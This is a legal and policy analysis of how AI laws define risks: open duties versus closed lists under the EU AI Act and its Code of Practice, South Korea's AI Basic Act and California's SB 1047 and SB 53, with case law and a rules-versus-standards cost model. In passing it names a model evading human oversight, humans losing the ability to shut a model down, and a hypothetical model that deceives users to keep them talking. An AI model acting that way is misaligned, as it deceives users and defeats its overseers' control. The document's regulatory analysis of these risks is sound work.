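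A risk can spread along the value chain if training has made the model itself flattering and possessive, because other companies' tutoring and customer service products may inherit the trait. If users' dependence comes from one app that gives the model a romantic character and sends them reminders when they stay away, the model's developer can argue that the risk doesn't spread.

The risk therefore probably qualifies if the dependence comes from the model. But a developer could make a respectable legal argument for leaving it out, relying on ELIZA and the missing figure. Karathanasis worries about this kind of argument. The Chair AI Regulation's summary describes a provider that admits a risk is significant but denies that it is "systemic", or claims that it doesn't fit any category in the Code. The ambiguity could also hurt companies, since the AI Office can choose the broader reading.

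### Article 9: an open duty behind a closed gate

The AI Act contains another open duty, which is more demanding in some respects. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any others that emerge from data collected after release. They then have to reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. Article 9 does not require the harm to spread, affect the EU market or depend on advanced capabilities, so unfair treatment of a few job applicants could be enough.

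However, the duty applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and that classification is mostly a closed list. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* summarises the categories, which include safety components of products, critical infrastructure, exam grading, recruitment, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts. The provider of exam-grading software must therefore search for any foreseeable risk to students, but Article 9 doesn't require the provider of a text-based companion app to look for emotional dependence, however obvious the danger, because such apps aren't on the list. The Act's separate ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities might apply in a serious enough case, but it doesn't require a general search for risks.

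Even for listed uses, Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. This limit makes sense for a product law, since a provider can't redesign its customers' businesses, but it leaves out harms that arise mainly from how a whole sector uses AI.

Legislators and the Commission can change which AI systems count as high-risk. The Commission has to review the list of high-risk uses every year (European Commission, 2025). The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, also changed what counts as a safety component. According to DLA Piper, AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, quality control or performance optimisation doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The law also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so providers don't yet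 have to follow Article 9 (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

Article 55 also applies only to some models, but the test is what a model can do, with computing power as the usual evidence. Kierans and colleagues give the example of recruitment, where a system that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because of its use, while the general model underneath it may pose systemic risks during training, before anyone has chosen a use. A capability test therefore suits dangers that nobody has linked to a particular use, but it misses some others. A fairly small model could do great damage if an electricity company gave it control of the grid, although Article 9 would eventually cover that use.

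### South Korea's duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 32 requires developers of AI systems above a computing threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's lifecycle, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It neither lists the risks nor describes them in general terms, so it is even more open than Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

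The final decree specifies in detail which systems the duty covers, but gives very little detail about which risks it covers. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains that a system must meet all three criteria: its training used at least 10^26 operations, it represents state-of-the-art technology, and it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Park (2026), in *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act*, found that no Korean model had reached it and that only a few American models, such as recent versions of GPT and Grok, probably had.

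The last criterion makes the duty slightly circular, because a developer has to judge whether its system could have widespread and significant effects before it has any legal duty to identify the system's risks. A company that hasn't looked for such effects may sincerely believe that the criterion doesn't apply. The EU mostly avoids this problem through its presumption about models above the computing threshold.

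The ministry put more detail into non-binding guidelines. Eichen reports that, under these guidelines, developers should look for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse, using research, past incidents and red teaming. They should update this work every quarter and report newly discovered risks within a month. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams should assess the risks. The guidelines give better guidance on evidence than the AI Act does, but neither specifies how strong the evidence must be. Park, who sits on the country's national AI strategy committee, called the obligations in the guidelines "broad and ambiguous" and asked the ministry to refine them.

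Article 32 also requires the ministry to publish a formal notice on how developers should carry out the duty. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* described a draft from before the Act took effect. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the software industry group BSA, in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), asked the ministry to postpone it until the government had finished revising the Act. In September, the Korean news report *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026) described the response to new risks such as AI agents as unfinished. Article 32 already covers the risks of agents built on a qualifying system, since it excludes no kind of risk, but developers lack an official explanation of how to assess those risks.

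Companies also face little pressure so far. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for a year. According to Park, the ministry will investigate only significant cases during that time, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

### Does the open duty only rename the uncertainty?

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the AI Act creates more uncertainty than it resolves. Risk-based regulation needs science to establish where a danger begins, and the science of general-purpose models isn't advanced enough to do that. Legislators felt they had to act anyway, so they used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for what they didn't know. Courts, regulators and companies then have to find experts who can give the term a meaning. By this stage, in Carey's view, the uncertainty has become a stable part of the law.

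Carey then concludes that developers largely supply the content themselves, through their own risk procedures and their part in drafting the Code of Practice and technical standards. Carey expects this to favour risks that engineers can measure. The evidence is a late draft of the Code, which moved risks to fundamental rights from the group that every signatory had to consider to a group for "potential consideration". Carey also finds a gap between models and the systems built on them. With the romantic companion app, for example, the model's developer bears the duty on systemic risk, while the company that designs the app may have to do little more than tell users they are talking to an AI.

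The delegation argument is the strongest of these, though developers don't have complete control. Carey reports that more than a thousand interested parties took part in the consultation on the Code. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission can disagree.

The argument about uncertainty gives weaker support to a closed list, which Carey doesn't propose. One of Carey's own examples counts against such a list. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists thought this would protect stocks. They later realised that catching the large fish removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. The regulation was precise and easy to enforce, but the science behind it was wrong. A closed list of AI risks could fail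 in the same way even while developers complied with it.

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues more generally that fixed legal categories imply a certainty about AI that nobody has. The article proposes provisional categories that specialists from several disciplines revise repeatedly. It criticises the AI Act for treating systemic risk as a settled concept and a technical property of models, when much depends on where and how people use them. Khutsishvili therefore finds the category too fixed, while Carey finds it too open. Both can be right, because the definition is vague about which harms count but ties them fairly rigidly to a model's capabilities.

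Carey ends with legal scholar Julia Black's observation that regulators don't know where the next big failure will come from but have to act as if they did. A closed list is the clearest example of this. Neither a closed list nor an open duty covers a hazard that no one could have foreseen. The open duty matters most when a developer's staff have seen signs of a danger that legislators haven't heard of, because Article 55 then requires the company to assess the danger if it fits the definition of systemic risk.

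A company has some reason not to look too closely, because each new systemic risk it finds brings more work. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which described a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formally correct procedures. Judging developers by what a competent company would have foreseen removes much of the benefit of not looking, provided the AI Office is willing to question a report that omits a risk.

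## How the EU Code of Practice combines a list with an open duty

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice agrees to assess four named risks, whatever it thinks of them, and to search for any others that its model might pose. Both commitments appear in Measure 2.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets them out as two tracks that join once the signatory has a final list of systemic risks. Only unnamed risks can be dropped before that point, and the work afterwards is nearly the same for every risk on the list.

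### The open search

The signatory first lists the risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five broad types, all taken from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Almost any serious harm fits at least one type, so the appendix adds examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, harm to the environment, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent.

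Each signatory bases this list on research, incident records and what it knows about its own and similar models. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. The AI Office can therefore raise a new hazard with every signatory without amending the Code, although each signatory still decides whether the hazard is systemic.

The provider then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, which restate the three elements of the Act's definition of systemic risk. It adds six contributing characteristics: a risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk, from a model's ability to evade human oversight to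 the number of people who use it.

Finally, the signatory decides which candidates are systemic risks stemming from its model. The word "essential" implies that a candidate must have all three essential characteristics to qualify. The Code doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight each has, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same candidate.

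### The four specified risks

Measure 2.1 adds the specified systemic risks to whatever the search has found. Appendix 1.4 defines them:

- CBRN risks come from enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure.
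- Harmful manipulation means deliberately distorting what people believe or do, when the targets are whole populations or people who make important decisions.

None of these has a numerical threshold. The cyber item expressly includes making attacks easier for malicious actors, so a developer has to consider attacks that a hacker supervises at every stage, which California's definition most likely leaves out. In the Code's glossary, "including" also introduces a non-exhaustive list, so a signatory can't confine its assessment to the examples in each definition.

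According to Appendix 1.4, the four risks follow from the same types, characteristics and sources that signatories use in their own search, together with international approaches. In effect, the drafters did this search for all signatories and made part of the result mandatory. The Code can therefore require slightly more than Article 55. A model that is strong at mathematics but weak at persuasion might pose no manipulation risk that meets the Act's definition, yet its developer would still have to assess manipulation. The assessment could be short, because the Code requires scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

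### Where the tracks differ in force

| | Specified systemic risk | Any other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving it out | Not possible | Possible if the signatory concludes that it isn't systemic |
| Deciding what is acceptable | Measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities | The same kind of tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk |
| Forecasting | An estimate of when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | An estimate only if the signatory uses tiers |

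A tier marks a level of danger. For cyber offence, one tier might begin when a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in ordinary office software without human help, and a higher one when it can do the same to a power station's control system. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier beyond what the model can do now, so the developer has to define a more dangerous level before any of its models reaches it, and describe the safeguards that level would require. The developer still chooses where the tiers lie and which are acceptable, much as under SB 53, but it has to justify those choices in a framework it submits to the AI Office.

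The exception for other risks makes sense because some harms don't rise steadily with capability. A very capable model can be fair to job applicants while a mediocre one is biased, so capability tiers would be a poor measure of discrimination. But the AI Office will find it harder to check a criterion that a company has invented for a single risk than to check whether a test result reaches a tier.

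In other respects the tracks have equal force. For every risk on the final list, the signatory must develop scenarios, run evaluations, estimate the risk and monitor it after release. Measure 4.2 allows the signatory to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Once the signatory has identified an unnamed risk, that risk can therefore stop a release just as a biological weapons risk can. This gives a company that wants to release a model a reason to set a high bar for identifying such risks.

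The Model Report is the main check on that temptation. Measure 7.3 requires signatories to describe how they searched the five types of risk, so a company can't submit only its results on the four specified risks. However, the measure doesn't expressly require the company to list the risks it considered and rejected, or to give its reasons for rejecting each one. Measure 10.1 partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and supply them on request. The AI Office can therefore find out why a report omits discrimination, for example, but only if an official thinks to ask. The public will often see less, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

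### Manipulation and mental health, side by side

Suppose the developer of the warm, patient model in the earlier example of emotional dependence has signed the Code and is preparing a more capable successor. One employee thinks political campaigners could use the new model to manipulate voters, and another thinks it will damage the mental health of people who already spend hours a day with the current one.

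The manipulation risk goes on the final list automatically. Mental health is only an example under Appendix 1.1, so it is a candidate for that list. The developer must draw on the example when it searches for risks, but it can still argue, as it could under Article 55 alone, that dependence isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

The contributing characteristics don't help the worried employee much. Damage to mental health certainly grows with a model's reach, and probably with its ability to remember and console. But the other four characteristics fit a sudden catastrophe better than a slow decline. Loneliness doesn't spread quickly through a population, it rarely sets off a chain reaction, many people recover from it, and no small group of attackers causes it. These characteristics aren't essential, so lacking them doesn't disqualify the risk, but a developer looking for reasons to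 reject it would still find several.

If the developer rejects it, the procedure for mental health ends there. The rest of the comparison assumes that the developer identifies the risk.

It now needs scenarios for both risks. In a manipulation scenario, a political consultancy might run thousands of accounts that befriend undecided voters and try to influence them for weeks. In a mental health scenario, users with depression might gradually replace their friends and therapist with the model.

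Evaluations are much easier to design for manipulation than for harm to mental health. Researchers can survey volunteers' opinions before and after some talk to the model and others talk to a skilled human campaigner. The definition in Appendix 1.4 stresses long exchanges and influence that people can't detect, so a careful developer would spread the conversations over several days and test whether the volunteers notice the influence. A laboratory can also measure some warning signs for mental health, such as how often the model discourages a simulated patient from seeing a doctor. But the harm takes months to develop and depends on who the user is, so the developer would need surveys, interviews or usage records from the current model, all of which the Code allows.

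Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but only as part of evaluating a risk already on the list. If the developer had rejected the mental health risk, testers studying manipulation might still notice that the model makes users feel guilty for ending a conversation, which would give the developer a reason to reconsider mental health.

The estimates can be rough in both cases. The Code accepts a probability distribution, but also a label such as "moderate" or a combined rating such as unlikely but high-impact.

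The developer must then define tiers for manipulation. It might set one where the model persuades as well as a professional campaigner, and a higher one where long, personalised conversations persuade far better than any human. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached. Tiers would work poorly for mental health, because the same conversational skill can comfort one person and isolate another. The developer could instead decide to hold the model back if heavy users in a three-month trial became measurably lonelier than similar people who used the old version. That criterion would be demanding, and the Code would also accept a weaker one if the developer could justify it. The Code would not require a forecast for mental health.

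After release, the developer must report serious incidents whether or not it had identified the risk. If it learns that its model was involved in serious harm to someone's mental health, it must normally tell the AI Office within 15 days, or within 10 days if the person died. It must also consider such incidents when it next searches for systemic risks, which it does before releasing a new model and whenever events materially undermine its reasons for judging the existing risks acceptable. A developer that rejects the mental health risk in March may therefore have to reconsider it by the summer. This works best for sudden harms, because a small harm spread across many people, such as a slight increase in loneliness, may never produce an incident to report.

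The two risks can also overlap. If the developer had trained its model to keep people talking, and the model did so by deceiving them, a regulator could call that a strategic distortion of behaviour aimed at a large population. At least part of the mental health problem would then count as harmful manipulation, and the developer couldn't screen it out. Kind responses alone wouldn't meet the definition, even if they made users just as dependent.

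### From six named risks to four

The Code reached this form after three drafts, during which the compulsory list became shorter and the duty to identify risks beyond it eventually became stronger. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 independent experts with developing the Code.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) named six risks: early versions of the final four, large-scale illegal discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. Signatories "may identify further systemic risks", so a company could have followed the Code's procedure by assessing only the six. However, the preamble said that gaps in the Code did not remove a company's responsibility for other risks. The drafters also asked for advice on where AI-generated child sexual abuse material belonged,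 which suggests that they had no settled test for what should be on the list.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) set out ten considerations behind its choice of risks. Some came from the AI Act's definition and others from the nature of the harm, such as how fast it develops. The last three were practical: whether major international frameworks already recognise the risk, whether a model's developer can assess it, and whether existing work has shown how to do so.

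These practical considerations help explain why the same few risks appear in so many laws and company policies. A risk was more likely to join the list if other lists already included it and if somebody had built a test for it. This is a reasonable way to choose what to make compulsory, since requiring an assessment that nobody can carry out achieves little. But it favours the dangers that companies and governments studied first. These considerations don't appear among the characteristics in the final Code, which refers only to "international approaches" when it introduces the four specified risks.

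The December draft named five risks. It moved automated AI research into a broader item on loss of human oversight and kept illegal discrimination, with notes that excluded intentional misuse and lawful free expression. The open part of the Code became compulsory, though signatories only had to commit to "considering" further risks, including invasions of privacy, infrastructure failures and environmental damage.

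The AI Office added a note to this draft suggesting that the lists might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every developer, including those that don't sign. The lists stayed in the final Code. A developer that doesn't sign therefore still has the open duty in Article 55, but no text names the four risks as ones it must address.

### The fight over the third draft

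In March 2025 the drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list, leaving the current four risks. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed signatories to "selecting" systemic risks significant enough to warrant further assessment. An appendix divided the risks into those that every signatory had to select and those it only had to consider, which included discrimination and risks to privacy and other fundamental rights.

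The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, objected within the month. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the draft discouraged companies from assessing these risks. A signatory had to consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but could select it for assessment only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT considered this second condition unnecessary, because the duties on systemic risk already apply only to the most capable models. It argued that developers should instead look at the scale of a model's effects, including ordinary harms that the model's enormous reach makes worse.

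CDT is right that the AI Act links systemic risk to reach as well as capability. But the drafters didn't invent the "specific to" test, since Article 3's definition applies those words to the risk as well as to the kind of model. CDT has a better argument that needs no change to the test. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but could also be more prejudiced against it. If prejudice can grow with capability, some discrimination meets even a fairly strict reading of the definition.

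CDT quotes the drafters' justification that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt better with the optional risks, but it found gaps in each of those laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies only to a small group of companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and contains no assessment of fundamental rights. Whether data protection law covers a model depends on the case. The AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems don't cover every product built on a general model, and even when they do, the company that makes the product often can't correct a bias in a model it bought. These gaps are the most persuasive part of the submission because the drafters relied on those laws to justify making the risks optional.

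The legislators who had negotiated the Act were angrier. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported on 26 March that eight of them, from several parties, had written to the Commission. The signers included Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the EU's governments in the negotiations. They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "entirely voluntary", which they said was never the intention. They argued that a model's capability was relevant only to whether it fell under the rules, not to which risks its developer must then assess, and they accused the drafters of confusing the two questions.

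"Entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration with respect to democracy, because election manipulation was still on the compulsory list. The letter also has the same problem as CDT's argument, which is that if capability matters only when deciding which models the rules cover, the words "specific to" in the definition of systemic risk add very little to the definition. A court would probably give more weight to those words than to what the negotiators remembered meaning by them. Even so, the letter was politically awkward for the Commission, because its signers urged the Commission to reject any Code that failed to protect these rights.

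Technology companies wanted less in the Code. In *AI Act* (2025), the trade association CCIA Europe complained on the day of publication that the final text "still imposes a disproportionate burden" on developers. According to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the association also thought the Code was too prescriptive and broader than the Act, but accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. Another industry group, the Information Technology Industry Council, asked the Commission for "clear and well-scoped" guidelines.

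### What each side got

The final text improved the search for risks but did not include the longer compulsory list that the rights groups and legislators wanted. It no longer has a separate group of optional risks. Every signatory must search for all five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. The examples now also include public mental health and concentration of power, which the December draft didn't mention by name. Signatories must also describe their search to the AI Office.

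Their main objection still applies, because a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, an essential characteristic under Appendix 1.2. A company can therefore consider discrimination in good faith and decide that it needs no further assessment. CDT had also complained that outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had identified. The final Code has a similar weakness in its monitoring after release. Independent evaluators get access to the model to study an identified risk, but the measure doesn't require them to look for risks the company missed.

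The legislators' reactions to the Code were mixed, and some both praised and criticised it. Benifei told Andrews's publication that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. Benifei also joined a group of members of Parliament in protesting about last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk assessment. The group asked why most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft when Parliament had not. Within a week, Benifei and a fellow co-chair of Parliament's working group on the Act called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). They probably thought a flawed text was better than none. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) records that they also urged the Commission and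 national governments to resist attempts to dilute the Code.

Industry got a shorter compulsory list than in the first two drafts and some freedom to choose acceptance criteria, but developers must still search for risks that are not on the list. CCIA Europe's claim that the Code goes beyond the Act is weak here, because Article 55 already requires developers to assess every kind of systemic risk, and the Code mostly supplies a method. The claim is more plausible when a model barely poses one of the specified risks, as with the mathematical model and manipulation, but a company that objects can decline to sign the Code and show compliance another way.

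The experts who led the drafting read the duty fairly narrowly. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 developers. They regard the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition, and they asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. This would give developers more certainty but also strengthen the argument for leaving out discrimination or emotional dependence.

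### Guidance in 2026

The AI Office and the Code's signatories have been discussing how to apply the Code in a taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises a meeting on 17 July 2026 and mentions no proposal to change the four specified risks or the examples in Appendix 1.1. Two of the topics discussed are relevant to how the tracks work in practice.

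Some safety frameworks include clauses that let a company reconsider its approach if a competitor releases a dangerous model. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office would accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The clauses could weaken the acceptance criteria for specified risks as easily as for any others, since a risk tier that a company must measure is of limited use if the company can disregard it after a competitor's release.

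The AI Office also explained how developers can assess systemic risks using records of how people use a model after release. This advice is most useful for harms that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as damage to mental health. A developer that studies how its heaviest users behave over several months will have much better evidence for deciding whether the risk is systemic, and will find it much harder to justify leaving the risk out if that evidence points to harm.

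## Legal certainty and the cost of precision

If a developer and a regulator disagree about whether a law covers a hazard, a court makes the final decision. Judges interpret lists using long-standing presumptions called canons of construction, two of which affect how much certainty a list of AI risks can give. A judge will set either one aside if the law's wording or purpose clearly supports a different reading.

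*Expressio unius* is the presumption that naming some things implies excluding others. A café that advertises free refills of tea and coffee hasn't promised free refills of orange juice. The weapons item in SB 53 names only CBRN weapons, so a developer could argue that California left cyber weapons out of that item on purpose. The legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking, which arguably strengthens this reading, because the drafters evidently had hacking in mind when they wrote the list.

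Under the presumption of *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things that resemble the items before it. In 1931 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of William McBoyle, who had moved a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The statute covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, but the Court read the list as limited to vehicles that travel on land. Congress added aircraft in 1945. A general phrase can therefore fail to cover a new technology even when its wording seems broad enough.

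### Applying the canons to SB 1047

California's vetoed bill named three critical harms: mass casualties from CBRN weapons, mass casualties or very large losses from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and similar harm from crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight. Its residual clause added "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

*Expressio unius* has little force against this clause as a whole, because the clause expressly includes harms beyond the three. It might still matter for harms that nearly match one of the three. Suppose hackers followed a model's instructions and destroyed a large online retailer's records, causing $600 million in damage. That exceeds the bill's $500 million threshold, but a retailer probably isn't critical infrastructure. The developer could argue that the legislature had considered cyberattacks and chosen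 to cover only those on critical infrastructure, so the residual clause doesn't cover other cyberattacks. The state could reply that the clause applies based on the severity of a harm, regardless of its target, but it would still have to explain how a retailer's losses endanger public safety and security.

To apply *ejusdem generis*, a court would have to decide what the three named harms have in common. It could say that they all involve a weapon, an attack or a crime, or that they are all enormous. The deadly riot from the earlier hypothetical cases would probably qualify on either reading, since inciting people to kill is a crime. The 80 deaths that follow a chatbot's bad medical advice would qualify only on the second, broader reading. The market crash that a lawful trading agent sets off would be hard to include on either, because a financial loss does not fit easily within "public safety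 and security".

A reasonable argument for the broader answer is that the clause uses severity as its own test of similarity, and courts need the canon mainly when a general phrase gives no indication of how similar a new case must be. But California's Civil Code includes the maxim that particular expressions qualify general ones, which supports the narrower answer. A developer reading SB 1047 in 2024 could not have known whether it had to assess harmful medical advice. SB 53 does not require that assessment. Dropping the clause made the law more certain but left out deaths caused by such advice.

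### When vagueness defeats a law

An unclear residual clause can also be unconstitutional. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that set a 15-year minimum sentence for people who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. The law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The lower courts had counted Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as a violent felony.

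The Supreme Court held that the residual clause was too vague to enforce. Judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done, and they didn't know how much risk the clause required. The named crimes were little help because they differ so much in how dangerous they are. The Court had already tried to use them as a guide, following *ejusdem generis*. In 2008 it decided that drunk driving didn't qualify because, unlike burglary and the other named crimes, it doesn't involve purposeful, violent and aggressive conduct. Three years later, in a case about fleeing from the police in a car, it largely set that test aside.

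An AI law with a residual clause would probably survive such a challenge. In *Johnson*, the Court expressly accepted laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and a regulator would normally be judging a real company's work on a real model. However, a duty to assess risks before release requires the developer to imagine harms that haven't happened, which is close to the problem of imagining an ordinary burglary. SB 1047 at least gave developers a measure of severity for its residual clause, because they could compare a harm with mass casualties or a loss of $500 million.

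Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items marketed for use with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can study the relevant law in advance and ask the authorities what it means, and that the consequences of a mistake are less severe than prison. This reasoning applies well to AI developers, since the companies with the heaviest duties can easily afford lawyers. But there are limits. In 2012 the Court left the indecency law in place but set aside sanctions against two television networks, because the Federal Communications Commission had not given them fair notice that it would treat fleeting expletives and brief nudity as indecent.

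EU law reaches a similar result through Article 49 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires criminal penalties to have a legal basis that people could foresee. The Court of Justice applies a version of this principle to large administrative fines, such as those for cartels. The principle can be met even if a business needs legal advice to foresee the consequences of its conduct. In 2015 the Court upheld fines against AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels but didn't sell the products whose prices they fixed. No earlier judgment of the Court had dealt directly with such a firm, but the Court thought that, with proper advice, AC-Treuhand should have expected a penalty.

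The duty to assess systemic risks is probably clear enough to support a fine in an obvious case, such as when a developer never considered biological weapons. A fine for leaving out emotional dependence would be easier to challenge, because it would rest on the looser of two plausible readings of "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The Commission could defend such a fine more easily if it published that reading before fining anyone.

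### An undefined term in a federal proposal

A text can pass these legal tests and still leave people unsure what to do. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines it provision by provision. The blueprint would have companies evaluate risks from cyber and CBRN capabilities, loss of control, misalignment and progress towards recursive self-improvement. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

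Khan compares this with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Congress passed that law in 2022, and four years later the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. The comparison is worrying because cyber incidents are much more familiar than, say, a model escaping its developer's control.

The lack of a definition of severe risk weakens whistleblower protection most. An engineer who sees an alarming test result has to decide whether it amounts to a severe risk before telling anyone, and could lose the law's protection if a court later disagrees. The lack of a definition matters less for evaluations, because the list of domains already tells the company what to test. But Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. A company required to assess these risks would not know what an adequate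 assessment looked like.

The blueprint would also override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan warns that courts will define this phrase in litigation if Congress doesn't. For example, a state might require developers to study emotional dependence. The blueprint would override that law if dependence is a frontier safety risk but not if it is an ordinary consumer problem, and it provides no way to tell which it is.

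### What precision costs

Congress could define "severe risk" in great detail, but that would take years of expert work, and the result might be wrong. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) provides the usual economic model of this choice, which starts from the trade-off that rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply.

The rule is cheaper when *n* × *s* is greater than *F*, where *n* is the number of times the rule is applied, *s* is the saving each time, and *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule.

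Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a regulator spends an extra $2 million on biologists, trials and industry consultation to specify how developers must test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Each assessment then costs $100,000 less, because the developer's lawyers and the regulator's staff no longer have to work out what an adequate test is. The rule breaks even after 20 assessments.

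This calculation assumes that the rule and the standard protect the public equally well. A closed list may miss a hazard that a developer would have found under an open duty. Let *h* be the expected harm per assessment that only the open duty would prevent. The rule is then better when *n* × (*s* − *h*) exceeds *F*. If the missed hazard would cause $1 billion of harm, the result depends on its probability as follows.

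| Chance, per assessment, that only the open duty prevents a $1 billion harm | Expected harm | Assessments needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | 20 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $50,000 | 40 |
| 1 in 12,500 | $80,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | The rule never breaks even |

The answer changes when the expected harm per assessment reaches the saving per assessment. Beyond that point, more assessments don't help, because each one adds at least as much expected harm as it saves in legal and technical work. The change happens between probabilities as close as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, and no expert could defend one of these estimates over the other for a hazard that legislators haven't thought of.

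The relevant probability is also lower than the chance that an unlisted hazard exists, because the developer must find and fix the hazard for the open duty to help. If such a hazard arises in one model in 1,000, and developers under an open duty find and fix a tenth of them, the probability is 1 in 10,000. If developers search carelessly and find none, the open duty costs more and prevents nothing, and the rule is again better after 20 assessments. The economic case for an open duty therefore depends heavily on how well companies search.

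### Few developers, many releases

Kaplow's model seems at first to support using standards for frontier AI, because there are so few developers. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code had 5 to 15 companies in mind. When thousands of firms would each have to pay a lawyer to interpret a vague duty, a regulator can save them a lot of money by specifying once what the duty requires, but the saving is much smaller when there are only five firms.

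But *n* is the number of times the law is applied, and one developer may apply it many times. If five labs each released four models a year, they would reach 20 assessments within a year, or sooner if they also assessed updates and internal uses. A rule that lasted five years would easily repay its cost. If the science changed so fast that the regulator had to spend another $2 million rewriting the rule every year, the rule would barely break even.

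Hazards also differ in how often they recur. Developers face much the same question about biological weapons with every capable AI model, so a detailed testing rule saves money each time. A rule on how trading agents might cause a market crash could cost just as much to write but apply to only three AI models. The model therefore supports detailed rules for hazards that recur and an open duty for the rest.

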